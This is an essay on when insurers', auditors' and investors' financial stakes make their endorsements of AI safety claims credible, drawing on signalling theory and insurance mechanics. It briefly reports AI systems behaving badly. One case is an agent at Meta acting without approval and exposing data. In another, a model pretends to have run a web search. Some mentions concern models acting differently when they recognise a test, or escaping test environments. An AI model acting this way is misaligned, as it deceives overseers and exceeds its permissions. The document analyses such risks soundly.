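# When a Validator's Financial Exposure Makes Its Endorsement of an AI Safety Claim Credible

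## Who vouches for AI safety claims and who pays if they are wrong

Companies that build artificial intelligence make safety claims, which are statements that a system, or their way of managing it, keeps a named harm below some level. Insurers, auditors, certifiers and outside evaluators have begun to vouch for these claims, usually for money. A validator is a third party that publicly states that a safety claim is true or that a system meets a standard, and its statement is called an attestation or endorsement. A validator's financial exposure is how much of its own money it would lose if the claim proved false, and this amount varies between validators. Because a firm that pays for its mistakes has cause to avoid them, financial exposure may give readers a reason to believe an endorsement, but fees, ownership ties and thin capital can weaken or remove that reason.

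Suppose a retailer wants to buy an AI sales agent, a program that talks to shoppers, looks up their orders and changes their accounts. The developer claims that the agent will not leak customer data, and three validators back the claim. An auditor paid by the developer tested the agent and reports no leaks. An insurer has sold the developer a policy that pays out if data leaks. An investment fund that owns shares in the developer says publicly that it has studied the agent and trusts it. The scenario is realistic. Fortune (2025) described a startup that offers a safety standard, an audit and liability cover together, and gave a sales agent that exposes personal data as an example of the harm involved.

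The retailer has reasons both to believe and to doubt each of the three. Only the insurer has promised to pay for a leak, which makes it look the most credible, but it may have capped the payment at a sum it would hardly notice, or charged enough to profit even if it expects a leak. The fund could lose more than the insurer if a scandal sank the developer's shares. But it owned those shares before it said anything, and they gain value with every sale its praise brings in. The auditor perhaps has the least money at stake, but it may be the only one of the three that looked inside the system.

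The safety claim must also be defined precisely. Security Magazine's *3.7M Records Exposed, Many Belonging to Sears Home Services* (2026) covered three publicly exposed databases holding 3.7 million records from an AI assistant that handled scheduling, online chats and phone calls. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler, the researcher who found the databases, says they included names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. Because the exposure was in the databases, an auditor could have spent a month testing the assistant with trick questions and found nothing wrong.

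A case at Meta is harder to classify because two reports describe the AI agent's role differently. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reports that the agent acted without approval, which led to company and user data being exposed to employees who had no right to see it. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the agent gave faulty guidance and that an engineer exposed the data for about two hours by following it. An auditor and an insurer each have to decide whether such a case counts as a failure of the agent, and they may decide differently.

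### Why the buyer cannot check the claim

The retailer needs an endorsement because much of the evidence is private, so it cannot test the claim cheaply itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on anything more. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that perform or sell assessments, so they have an interest in concluding that more are needed. Still, the obstacle they describe is real. Some details are confidential for good reasons, and a developer that published exactly how its safeguards work would help people trying to get round them.

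The product also keeps changing as developers adjust the model and the software around it, and as users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". If a retailer reads a six-month-old certificate, the agent it describes may differ from the current one.

An audit can also miss rare failures. Suppose the auditor runs 5,000 test conversations and sees no leak. A standard rule of thumb puts the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, at three divided by the number of tests, or 6 in 10,000. An agent that handles 100,000 conversations a month could therefore pass the audit and leak sixty times a month. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to bridge the gap in scale between testing and deployment by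 extrapolating from the worst results in a small test. When it extrapolated from 900 samples to 90,000, 86 per cent of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful for ranking dangers but rather imprecise for pricing them.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, studied how much it would help to have better data. They took real conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They used real conversations partly because models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. When they asked a model to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests and 5.38 per cent of those from real conversations.

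Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by 1.75-fold on average when they used the company's own recent conversations and by 2.44-fold when they used a public collection. An outsider is therefore at a disadvantage, though not a crippling one for ordinary chat. They did not validate a public substitute for agents that use tools and act on accounts, which is what the retailer wants to buy. Even with private data, some forecasts were far off. For one form of misbehaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later counted 35.2. The method is also likely to miss the rarest failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

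### Ordinary failures, catastrophes, and who is hurt

How much a buyer can learn from a test or a payout depends on the kind of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) classifies accidents by whether they are small and frequent or sudden, infrequent and costing more than $100 million, and by whether the victim is a customer or a stranger. (Trout now works for a startup that sells AI insurance, but did the research before taking that job.) A chatbot user who follows bad advice and suffers minor harm is a customer with a small loss. A client whose core platform shuts down worldwide because a coding agent introduced a bug is a customer with a catastrophic loss. A copyright holder whose work the model reproduces is a stranger with a small loss. If a model copies itself from a test environment to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone has bought it, the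 victims are strangers with catastrophic losses.

The size of the harm matters because small, frequent failures leave a record. After a year of use, the retailer, the auditor and the insurer can all compare the claim with what happened, and a validator that endorses carelessly gets caught. But a claim that a catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance per year may go uncontradicted for decades, even if the true chance is fifty times higher.

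It matters whether the victim is a customer, because customers can take their money elsewhere. Drawing on the economics of product liability, Trout explains that buyers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives sellers some of the incentive to make it safer that courts and insurers would otherwise have to provide. That incentive weakens as the danger becomes harder for buyers to see. Strangers have no purchase to withhold, so they depend on the law, on regulators, or on somebody with money at risk who wants the harm prevented.

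The sales agent falls on both sides of this line. The retailer is the developer's customer. The shoppers whose addresses leak are not, and they never chose the agent, but as the retailer's customers they can put pressure on the retailer, which can use its contract to put pressure on the developer. If the model escapes from its test environment, the victims may have no contract with anyone involved. An endorsement of the sales agent's data handling is therefore almost no evidence about the developer's catastrophic risks, even if the same validator has endorsed the developer's claims about both.

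### How insurance moves a loss

An insurer takes a fixed payment, the premium, and in return promises to pay for certain losses. It does not promise to pay for all of them. The policyholder bears the first slice of each loss, the deductible. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. Exclusions name the kinds of loss for which it pays nothing. Most insurers also buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance. In one common form, which the NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, compiled by the association of US state insurance regulators, lists as "excess of loss", the insurer pays claims up to a set amount and the reinsurer pays the rest. (The same glossary gives "endorsement" a technical meaning, an amendment to a policy, which has nothing to do with vouching for anyone.)

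Suppose the developer buys insurance with a $250,000 deductible and a $10 million limit above it, and the insurer has reinsured everything beyond the first $1 million it pays. Any loss is then divided as follows.

| Who pays ($ million) | Leak costing 4 | Leak costing 40 | Excluded leak costing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, through the deductible | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Insurer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinsurer | 2.75 | 9 | 0 |
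| Nobody's policy: the developer, or the victims if it cannot pay | 0 | 29.75 | 4 |

The insurer's direct loss is $1 million whether the leak costs $4 million or $40 million, though it would still prefer the smaller leak because its reinsurer will charge more next year after a large one. The last row includes the victims. A developer without enough assets to pay the damages it owes is judgment-proof, meaning it loses nothing more from harm beyond what its assets can cover.

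The premium matters as much as the payout. If the developer pays $300,000 a year and the $4 million leak is the only one anyone fears, the insurer and reinsurer together break even, before expenses, at about an 8 per cent yearly chance of a leak. An insurer that privately put the chance at 5 per cent would gladly sell the policy. The sale therefore shows that the insurer thinks the premium is worth the risk, not that it expects no leak. A retailer would learn more from seeing the premium, the limit and the exclusions than from a badge reading "insured".

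Policy exclusions and definitions are still changing. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers were reviewing their policy wording after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Two of the unsettled points are whether an autonomous AI system fits a policy's definition of a cyber attacker and who is liable when the system's own actions cause the loss. Until insurers settle them, a buyer may not know whether a given leak falls in the first column of the table or the last.

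It can also be hard to tell whose money is at risk. A managing general agent selects and prices risks under its own brand, while another company's capital pays the claims. The NAIC glossary defines fronting as an arrangement in which an insurer issues the policy and passes the entire risk to a reinsurer for a commission. A developer can insure itself through a captive, an insurer it owns, so its own money is at stake. A mutual, by contrast, belongs to all its policyholders, so one developer's accident costs the others money.

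Insurance also gives the developer less reason to spend money on prevention. It stood to lose $4 million from a leak before it bought cover, and now stands to lose $250,000. Economists call this moral hazard, and it can grow with the policy limit. Insurers can counter it with tools such as deductibles, lower premiums for safer practice, monitoring, and refusal to pay after gross negligence. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that these tools can more than make up for moral hazard where developers had too little reason to take care in the first place, but that this is far from automatic. For the retailer, this means the insurer's endorsement may change the risk it describes, because the agent could become safer if the insurer inspects well, or more dangerous if the insurer merely collects premiums.

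### What auditors, certifiers and rating agencies sell

The insurer's main product is a promise to pay, and its endorsement is partly a by-product. Other validators sell the judgment itself.

An auditor examines an organisation's records, systems and claims and gives an opinion on them, for a fee that the audited company normally pays. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures what a system or organisation is like. An audit may combine the two. Financial auditing has long suffered from what they call an "expectations gap", in which the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, although auditors have promised less than that. The retailer could make the same mistake by reading "we found no leaks in our tests" as "there will be no leaks". Outside evaluators, who test AI models without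 necessarily offering a formal opinion, also depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, so developers may not invite them back after a harsh report.

A certifier sells a mark showing that a product or company met a published standard when the certifier checked. For example, Underwriters Laboratories tests consumer products, and manufacturers pay for its mark when shoppers avoid goods that lack one. A mark is only as informative as its standard. If the standard requires only a written data-protection policy, a certifier can apply it correctly to a company that still leaks shoppers' addresses through an open database.

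A rating agency sells a grade rather than a pass-or-fail result. In finance, the grade indicates how likely a borrower is to repay. Under the usual issuer-pays arrangement, the borrower chooses and pays the agency. If the borrower defaults, investors lose money, while the agency keeps its fee but risks its reputation and sometimes a lawsuit.

The retailer can judge each of these by how much the endorsement changes its estimate of the chance of a leak. Suppose ten in every hundred agents on the market leak. An auditor that passes every agent leaves the estimate at 10 per cent, however thorough its report looks. If another auditor passes all ninety sound agents and only two of the leaky ones, an agent it approves has a 2-in-92 chance of leaking, about 2 per cent. The two auditors' reports might be worded identically. Readers therefore need to work out how far an endorsement should change their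 estimate of the chance of a named harm, given what the validator gains by endorsing and what it loses if the harm occurs. Signalling theory, the branch of economics that studies when a costly act reveals private knowledge, offers a way to do this.

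## How the prospect of a loss makes an endorsement informative

Suppose nobody has any money at stake. The sales agent's developer knows roughly how likely a leak is, the retailer does not, and the developer tells the retailer. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false, and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a listener can still learn something from cheap talk. The speaker can credibly report which of several ranges the truth lies in, but not where it lies within that range. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' preferences get closer.

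A textbook version of the model shows where the ranges come from. The agent's riskiness lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The retailer wants its precautions to match the risk, the developer wants them 0.1 lower, and each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If the retailer believed exact numbers, a developer whose agent has a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 to get the precautions it prefers, so the retailer cannot trust exact numbers. It can believe "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", and it responds with precautions at the middle of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose agent has a risk of 0.8 would like precautions of 0.7, which is nearer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it does best by reporting the higher range. If the developer wanted precautions 0.25 lower instead of 0.1, no dividing line would make its reports believable,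 and the retailer would learn nothing.

A lecture on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that a speaker who wants exactly what the listener wants can reveal everything, while one who wants the exact opposite can convey nothing. An auditor that collects a fee for a favourable report, and loses nothing if the report is wrong, conveys almost no information, because it prefers to say "safe" whatever it found. Real auditors do have something to lose, since they have reputations to protect and clients can sue them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end are statements that the listener can verify, so the speaker may keep quiet but cannot lie. Most endorsements of AI safety claims fall somewhere in between, and a validator's financial exposure helps determine where.

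### Signals that cost the wrong party more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines what an observer can learn from a message that is costly to send. Employers in the model cannot see how productive applicants are, but they can see how much education each has. The less productive applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the more productive are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group a half, counting effort and time as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else.

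If the bar is y, a less productive applicant nets 1 without education and 2 − y with it, and so stays away when y is above 1. A more productive applicant nets 2 − y/2 with education, and so enrols when y is below 2. Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. At 0.8 both groups would enrol, and at 2.5 neither would. The sorting depends on what Spence calls a critical assumption, that the signal costs less for more productive applicants. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

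The sorting can also be wasteful. Education in this example makes nobody more productive. If half the applicants belong to each group, an employer without a signal would pay everyone 1.5. With the signal, even the more productive group nets less than that.

A developer that buys a $500,000 advertising campaign to look safe has spent the money whether or not its agent leaks. If the maker of a leaky agent would spend the same sum and win the same sales, buyers cannot use the campaign to tell a leaky agent from a sound one. Such spending can still be informative in some cases. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work about speakers who can visibly throw money away as well as talk, which can make more outcomes possible than talk alone. But burned money separates speakers only if they gain different amounts from the listener's belief, for example because the maker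 of a sound agent expects more repeat business.

Biologists have argued about the same point. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that elaborate ornaments, such as the peacock's tail, handicap a male's survival in order to demonstrate his quality to potential mates. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how this idea became the leading explanation of honest signals and argue that it is wrong. The essential counterexample is in Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*. If animals could advertise any quality up to their true level without harm, but died if they exaggerated, they would all tell the truth and none would be harmed. The threat of a penalty would keep them honest even though none of them incurred it. The penalty need not be death, but it has to rise steeply just above the true level if honest signals are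 to do little harm to the animals that send them.

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to a much wider class of models. It proved that the cost to honest signallers has no effect on whether honesty is stable, and that this cost can even be negative, so that an honest signaller profits from the signal itself. A paid validator is in roughly this situation. A fee for endorsing does not by itself discredit the endorsement, as long as the validator's loss from a false endorsement would exceed the fee by enough. By the same reasoning, the expense of an assessment should not make a retailer trust it more.

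Lachmann and colleagues also explain why peacocks did not evolve a signal that takes fewer resources to produce. A peahen choosing a mate cannot check the quality that a tail signals, because it shows up only later, in the offspring. Sparrows signal fighting ability with a dark bib that takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows can test the signal by starting a fight, and they attack birds that exaggerate. Signals that take few resources can therefore work when the claim is easy to verify and somebody punishes liars. An endorsement about routine data leaks is more like the bib, because it is easier to check than an endorsement about a once-in-a-century catastrophe, which is more like the tail.

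### From warranties to insured debt

A warranty is an everyday example of a promise that costs more if the claim behind it is false. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers goods whose quality buyers cannot verify even after the sale. A car buyer, for example, cannot verify how well the car is built but can verify whether it breaks down. If the maker promises to pay $10,000 for a breakdown, the promise costs it $200 on average for a car with a 2 per cent chance of breaking down, and $1,500 for a car with a 15 per cent chance. Because the cost rises with the chance of a breakdown, the warranty meets Spence's condition without anyone having to design it that way.

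Grossman goes further, arguing that even a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again cannot pass off a bad product as a good one. A maker with a good product could always offer a full warranty, so a rational buyer treats anything less as a sign of low quality. The argument assumes that the seller knows the quality, that both sides can observe whether the product breaks down, and that the buyer's own behaviour does not cause the breakdown. The last assumption holds less well for AI insurance, because the buyer of the policy is the developer, whose behaviour strongly affects whether the agent leaks.

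*An Exploration of Competitive Signalling Equilibria with 'Third Party' Information Production* (Thakor, 1982) is the closest formal precedent for an insurer that vouches for an AI system. In its model, a borrower knows its chance of default better than lenders do but cannot convince them directly. An insurer spends money to investigate the borrower and uses what it learns to price insurance on the debt. The borrower chooses how much cover to buy at that price, and lenders infer its default probability from the choice. If the insurer finds a 1 per cent chance of default, it can sell $10 million of cover for about $100,000 plus its expenses, but if it finds a 5 per cent chance, it has to charge about $500,000 plus expenses. Lenders don't need to investigate the borrower themselves as long as they see what it bought and trust the insurer to charge for the risk it found.

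AI insurers hope to offer much the same thing as bond insurers, with the developer in place of the borrower and the retailer in place of the lender. The analogy is weaker because the retailer is using another party's insurance as evidence. Bond insurance pays the lender, whereas the developer's liability policy pays damages that the developer owes, possibly to somebody other than the retailer.

Economists have tested Thakor's idea on municipal bonds because American cities and towns disclose less than listed companies and many insure their debt. Kidwell, Sorensen and Wachowicz (1987), in *Estimating the Signaling Benefits of Debt Insurance*, compared new insured issues with similar uninsured ones. On average, insured issuers saved more in interest than they paid in premiums, and the net saving was larger for issuers with lower credit quality. This fits Thakor's model, but investors could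 also be accepting less interest simply because the debt is guaranteed, without learning anything about the issuer.

Bergstresser, Cohen and Shenai (2015), in *Skin in the Game*, avoided this problem by tracking the issuers' own credit ratings, which exclude the guarantee, month by month from 1990 to 2012. Upgrades made up 79.6 per cent of Standard & Poor's rating changes for issuers with insured bonds, against 59.9 per cent for issuers of uninsured bonds. Insured issuers also did better than uninsured ones that started with the same rating. The insurers had apparently noticed something that the rating agency, which had no money at risk in the bonds, had missed. Too few municipalities defaulted for the researchers to distinguish the two groups' default rates, so the evidence is limited to rating changes.

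Investors do not seem to have paid much for this information. In a sample of more than 700,000 bonds, *The Price of Safety* (Cornaggia, Hund and Nguyen, 2019) found that insurance lowered borrowing costs by an average of 0.09 percentage points before 2008, when nearly all the insurers had top ratings, and did not lower them on average afterwards. The later journal version, which covers 36 years, describes the value of insurance in revealing anything beyond ratings and other visible characteristics as "economically minimal". The insurers may still have picked sound towns, while bond buyers, who already had ratings, gave little weight to the insurers' choices. Buyers of AI agents have much less information than bond buyers did, so they could learn more from an informed insurer's choice, but the insurer also has less history to draw on.

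### The endorsement threshold

A simple model shows how large a validator's exposure has to be before its endorsement means anything. Suppose that:

1. The validator earns a fee F if it endorses, and keeps future business worth V that it would lose by refusing.
2. The harm happens with probability p.
3. If it happens, there is a probability q that somebody traces it to the system and makes the validator pay.
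4. The validator then loses L, counting only its own money.

Refusing earns nothing. Endorsing earns F + V at once and costs pqL on average, so the validator gains by endorsing as long as F + V is at least pqL. Rearranged, the condition is

p ≤ (F + V) / (qL)

The right-hand side is the endorsement threshold, the highest probability of harm at which endorsing is still worthwhile for the validator. The model leaves out the cost of the investigation, which the validator has already paid, and assumes that the validator cares only about its average gain.

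If an insurer receives $1.5 million for a policy with a $50 million limit, keeps the whole risk, and expects to pay for half of the harms that occur, its threshold is 1.5 / (0.5 × 50), or 6 per cent. If the developer is also likely to bring it $3 million of future business, the threshold rises to 4.5 / 25, or 18 per cent, even though the policy is the same. The retailer may not know about the future business.

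The insurer could also lose this business if it endorsed an agent that leaked, but counting this makes little difference. Adding the $3 million to the loss gives 4.5 / (0.5 × 53), or about 17 per cent. The difference is small because the insurer is certain to get the future business if it endorses, and loses it only if the agent leaks and somebody traces the leak.

The retailer can infer from an endorsement only that the validator puts the chance of harm below its threshold. If the threshold is 6 per cent, the validator's private estimate could be 5.9 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The usefulness of this bound depends on the agents in the market. Suppose that ninety in every hundred agents have a 2 per cent yearly chance of a serious leak and the other ten have a 15 per cent chance, so that an agent picked at random has a 3.3 per cent chance. An insurer with a threshold of 6 per cent endorses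 only the ninety, so its endorsement lowers the retailer's estimate from 3.3 to 2 per cent. An insurer with a threshold of 18 per cent endorses all hundred, so its endorsement leaves the estimate at 3.3 per cent.

As with the bar in Spence's example, the endorsement separates safe agents from unsafe ones only if the insurer's threshold lies between their probabilities of harm. If the worse agents had a 5 per cent chance of leaking instead of 15, the insurer with the 6 per cent threshold would endorse them too. The potential loss can also be too large. With a $200 million limit and the same $1.5 million fee, the threshold falls to 1.5 per cent and the insurer refuses even the good agents. Their developers would have to pay at least $2 million to get cover.

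The threshold depends heavily on L. If a certifier promises only to refund its fee, L equals F and the threshold is 1/q, which is never below 100 per cent, so the certifier can profitably endorse anything. Suppose instead that a validator vouches that a catastrophe has a yearly chance of at most one in 10,000. With a fee of $1.5 million and a q of one half, it would need to stand to lose $30 billion for the threshold to be that low. That is more than the roughly $20 billion that Trout takes as the most commercial insurers could cover for one company.

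### Reading a premium as a probability

For an insurer with no future business to consider, the threshold is the premium divided by the limit, and then by q. The $1.5 million premium in the example is 3 per cent of its limit, at the top of the usual range for technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers suppliers when their faulty product or service costs a client money. Trout gives typical rates for this and for cyber insurance, and estimates a rate for frontier AI catastrophes from conversations with insurers. The table converts these rates into thresholds for a loss that uses up the whole limit.

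| Type of cover | Yearly premium as a share of the limit | Threshold if the insurer pays for half of harms | Threshold if it pays for one harm in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05–0.5% | 0.1–1% | 0.5–5% |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3–3% | 0.6–6% | 3–30% |
| Frontier AI catastrophe | about 6–10% | 12–20% | 60–100% |

These are upper bounds, and the insurer's own estimate is usually lower because the premium also has to cover expenses and profit. But if a typical claim uses only a tenth of the limit, the same premium is compatible with claims ten times as frequent.

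Even with those corrections, the gap between the rows is large. A developer with cyber cover at 0.1 per cent of the limit has found an insurer willing to risk a thousand times the premium on nothing expensive happening. A developer that pays 10 per cent for catastrophe cover has found an insurer that could profit even if it expected to pay out the full limit once a decade. Both developers can truthfully say they are insured, but the second one's policy should worry the retailer, because an insurer that thought the danger remote could normally charge less, and a competitor would have reason to undercut it.

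A high price can have other causes, however. Trout expects the ambiguity of a new risk to push premiums up, and doubts that insurers would offer much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover without some intervention. Premiums can also be too low, because insurers entering a new market may cut prices to win customers and to collect data on losses that competitors will lack. In the model this data is part of V, since the insurer gets it only by writing the policy. A cheap policy from a newcomer is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same policy from an insurer that gains only the premium.

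### What has to be true for the threshold to work

The model assumes that a validator refuses when p is too high. An auditor with a fixed fee has to pass or fail the agent, so its refusal is informative. An insurer can raise its price instead of refusing. If it thinks the agent has a 30 per cent chance of a $50 million leak and expects to pay for such a leak half the time, it can charge anything above $7.5 million and make money on average. It can also keep the premium the same and exclude the harm it is worried about. Trout expects insurers that cover catastrophic AI risks at all to charge more than 10 per cent of the limit and add exclusions. A retailer that learns only that a policy exists can't tell whether the insurer did either of these things. This is why the lenders in Thakor's model have to see what the borrower bought.

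The validator must also be able to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. In the market described earlier, ninety agents have a 2 per cent chance of leaking and ten have a 15 per cent chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart expects to pay an average of $825,000 on each $50 million policy. At a premium of $1.5 million, it can insure all hundred and make a good profit without inspecting any of them. It has money at risk on every policy, but its endorsement does not help anyone identify the agents that are more likely to leak.

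The agents covered by such a policy may even be worse than average. If developers know their own risks, some makers of good agents will go without insurance rather than pay $1.5 million for cover that costs the insurer $500,000. Cornaggia and colleagues considered the same possibility for towns: if only the weaker issuers at a given rating bought insurance, investors might demand more interest on insured bonds than on uninsured ones, even though the insurance lowered each buyer's costs.

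Flo and Rudolf, who spent a month exploring whether to start an AI insurance company, list "our money is also on the line here" among the reasons a client might trust an insurer's advice. But they know that telling good AI systems from bad will be hard, and they report that the industry relies on claims histories, which new AI products do not have. For AI that does legal work, they planned to have lawyers count potentially costly mistakes in documents by the AI and by humans, and to raise the AI's count in case the lawyers were worse at spotting its errors. If the AI still did better, it would get the same insurance rates as a human lawyer at the same firm. This is a sensible way to use human lawyers' claims history in place of the AI's, but it works less well for harms that no human professional causes. They also thought the largest AI developers would know far more about their own risks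 than any insurer could.

Payment has to be enforceable, because the validator's expected loss depends on q as much as on L. Before an insurer pays for a leak, somebody has to notice it, trace it to the agent, and show that the policy covers it. If each of these steps succeeds four times in five, q is about one half. If q is one tenth, the $1.5 million policy with the $50 million limit has a threshold of 30 per cent. The insurer also influences q, since it decides whether to contest a claim, and Flo and Rudolf describe that stage as fundamentally adversarial. Wrongly imposed losses matter too. Lachmann and colleagues point out that if sparrows often misread one another's bibs, honest birds get into harmful fights. A validator that expects courts to blame it for leaks the agent did not cause will charge more for endorsing good agents, or stop endorsing them.

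Finally, the retailer has to know the terms. The limit printed on a policy can be misleading, because insurers often set a much lower limit for each claim. Trout gives the example of a technology company that has a $5 million limit per claim and faces fifty lawsuits after a breach. The lawsuits all stem from one error, so the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. If the $50 million policy had the same terms, L for a single leak would be $5 million and the threshold would be 60 per cent.

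Grossman suggests how a buyer should treat terms that it cannot see. Suppose a seller knows how many apples are in a closed box and can state a minimum on the label, but cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six", a careful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. A developer that advertises its insurance without disclosing the premium, limits or exclusions is like a seller who omits the label. It may have an innocent reason, since premiums are commercially sensitive and some exclusions could point attackers to weak spots, so a buyer should not always assume the worst. But a developer with a generous limit and no exclusion for data leaks could disclose those two facts with little risk, and a retailer that asks for them and gets no answer should give the policy almost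 no weight.

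## Which kinds of financial stake reward being right

A retailer that has seen every term of the insurance policy still has to decide what to make of praise from the investment fund that owns shares in the developer. Suppose the fund's shares are worth $200 million, a serious leak would cut their price by 20 per cent, and the fund's public praise raises the price by 1 per cent. Because the fund already owned the shares, a leak would cost it $40 million whether it praised the agent or kept quiet. Its praise can add at most $2 million to that loss, which is the amount the praise added to the shares' value. The fund therefore gains from speaking at almost any probability of a leak, and at every probability if it sells its shares before the leak comes out.

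The endorsement threshold must count only the loss that endorsing adds. An insurer that writes a policy adds a possible loss of up to the full policy limit, because it would owe nothing otherwise. Its policy is a stake in truth, which loses money if the claim is false. The fund's shares are mostly a stake in belief, which gains value when people accept the claim, whether or not it is true. Owning the shares gives the fund a reason to press the developer to prevent leaks, which may well make the agent safer, but the retailer can't learn much from the fund's praise.

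| Stake | Who pays, and when | Most the holder can lose | Can the holder get out early? | What it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance liability | Insurer, after a covered claim | Policy limit | Partly, through reinsurance | Truth, within the policy's terms |
| Guarantee | Guarantor, when the promised result fails | Amount guaranteed | Partly, through reinsurance | Truth |
| Escrowed bond | Validator, in advance; a neutral party releases the money after a defined failure | The deposit | Only by insuring the deposit | Truth, if the judge is neutral |
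| Retained first-loss share | Holder, as soon as losses arise | The whole share | Yes, unless a rule or contract forbids it | Truth, while the holder keeps it |
| Profit commission | Agent, through lower pay after claims | The commission, plus any repayment owed | Sometimes, if pay arrives before slow claims do | Truth, weakly |
| Reputation | Validator, when clients leave after a failure | Future profit | Owners can sell or close the firm | Not getting caught |
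| Equity in the developer | Shareholder, when the share price falls | Value of the shares | Yes, if the shares trade | Belief |
| Short position | Short seller, when the share price rises | No fixed maximum | Yes, on any trading day | Disbelief |

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. This gives it a reason to look for faults that others would prefer to ignore, but it also profits from a false accusation if investors believe it long enough. So its criticism needs checking as much as the fund's praise does. Praise from a short seller would be much more convincing, because it would cost the seller money.

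A validator can sometimes shed most of its exposure early and still have a stake that rewards being right. The insurer described earlier had a $1.5 million premium, a $50 million limit and a threshold of 6 per cent. If it passes nine-tenths of both the risk and the premium to a reinsurer, it keeps $150,000 against a possible loss of $5 million, and its threshold is still 6 per cent. But if the reinsurer has not looked closely and takes nine-tenths of the risk for only half the premium, the insurer keeps $750,000 against the same possible loss, and its threshold rises to 30 per cent. A hedge weakens the incentive to be right most when its seller knows less than the validator and charges too little.

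### Retained ownership as a signal

In *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, Leland and Pyle (1977) show how a stake can reveal what its holder knows. An entrepreneur knows what a project is worth on average, but outside investors do not. The entrepreneur sells some of the shares and keeps the rest. Keeping more shares concentrates the entrepreneur's wealth in one risky project, which a cautious person dislikes. It also leaves fewer shares to sell at an inflated price and more that pay only what the project really earns. Someone with a good project minds this less, so investors can treat a larger stake as a sign of a better project.

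In their worked example, if the interest rate is zero, the project's market value V exceeds its cost K by

V − K = −bZ[ln(1 − α) + α]

Here b measures how much the entrepreneur dislikes risk, and Z is the part of the project's risk that is unrelated to the wider market. An entrepreneur who keeps no stake signals that the project is worth only what it cost. Keeping 25 per cent signals an excess value of about 0.04bZ, keeping 50 per cent about 0.19bZ, and keeping 75 per cent about 0.64bZ. Doubling the stake from 25 to 50 per cent signals roughly five times as much excess value. To send this signal, the entrepreneur has to hold more of the project than they would choose to if they could prove its quality.

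Leland and Pyle also explain why company debt fails as a signal when borrowing is cheap. An owner can have the company borrow heavily for show, then cancel the effect by lending money privately. The same objection applies to any stake that the holder can secretly undo.

The theory applies most directly to insiders because the entrepreneur already has the knowledge that the stake reveals. An outsider has to investigate to get that knowledge, and one that buys shares without investigating shows only that it found the price attractive. Even if a fund inspects the agent and then buys more shares, the purchase shows only that the fund thinks the developer is a good investment, which could be true even if the agent has an occasional leak.

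In some "preliminary thoughts" at the end of the paper, Leland and Pyle extend the idea to firms that gather information about other people's assets. Such a firm could sell reports, but buyers can pass them on to others and may be unable to tell careful reports from careless ones. If they can't, every report sells for the same price and careless firms drive careful ones out of business. Leland and Pyle propose that the firm instead buy and hold the assets it judges good. Investors then have to trust the firm, and they can look at how much of their own money its organisers have put into it. An insurer that inspects an AI agent and keeps the risk resembles such a firm, whereas an auditor that sells a report and takes no financial position still faces the problems of selling information.

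The mortgage market provides some evidence for the theory. Lenders sell pools of loans to investors in slices, and the bottom slice takes the first losses. Begley and Purnanandam (2013), in *Design of Financial Securities*, found fewer foreclosures in residential deals with a larger bottom slice, after allowing for visible differences in the loans. The effect was concentrated in pools where sellers probably knew more about the loans than buyers did. However, the size of the bottom slice at issuance does not show who holds it a year later.

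### First-loss investors who could sell

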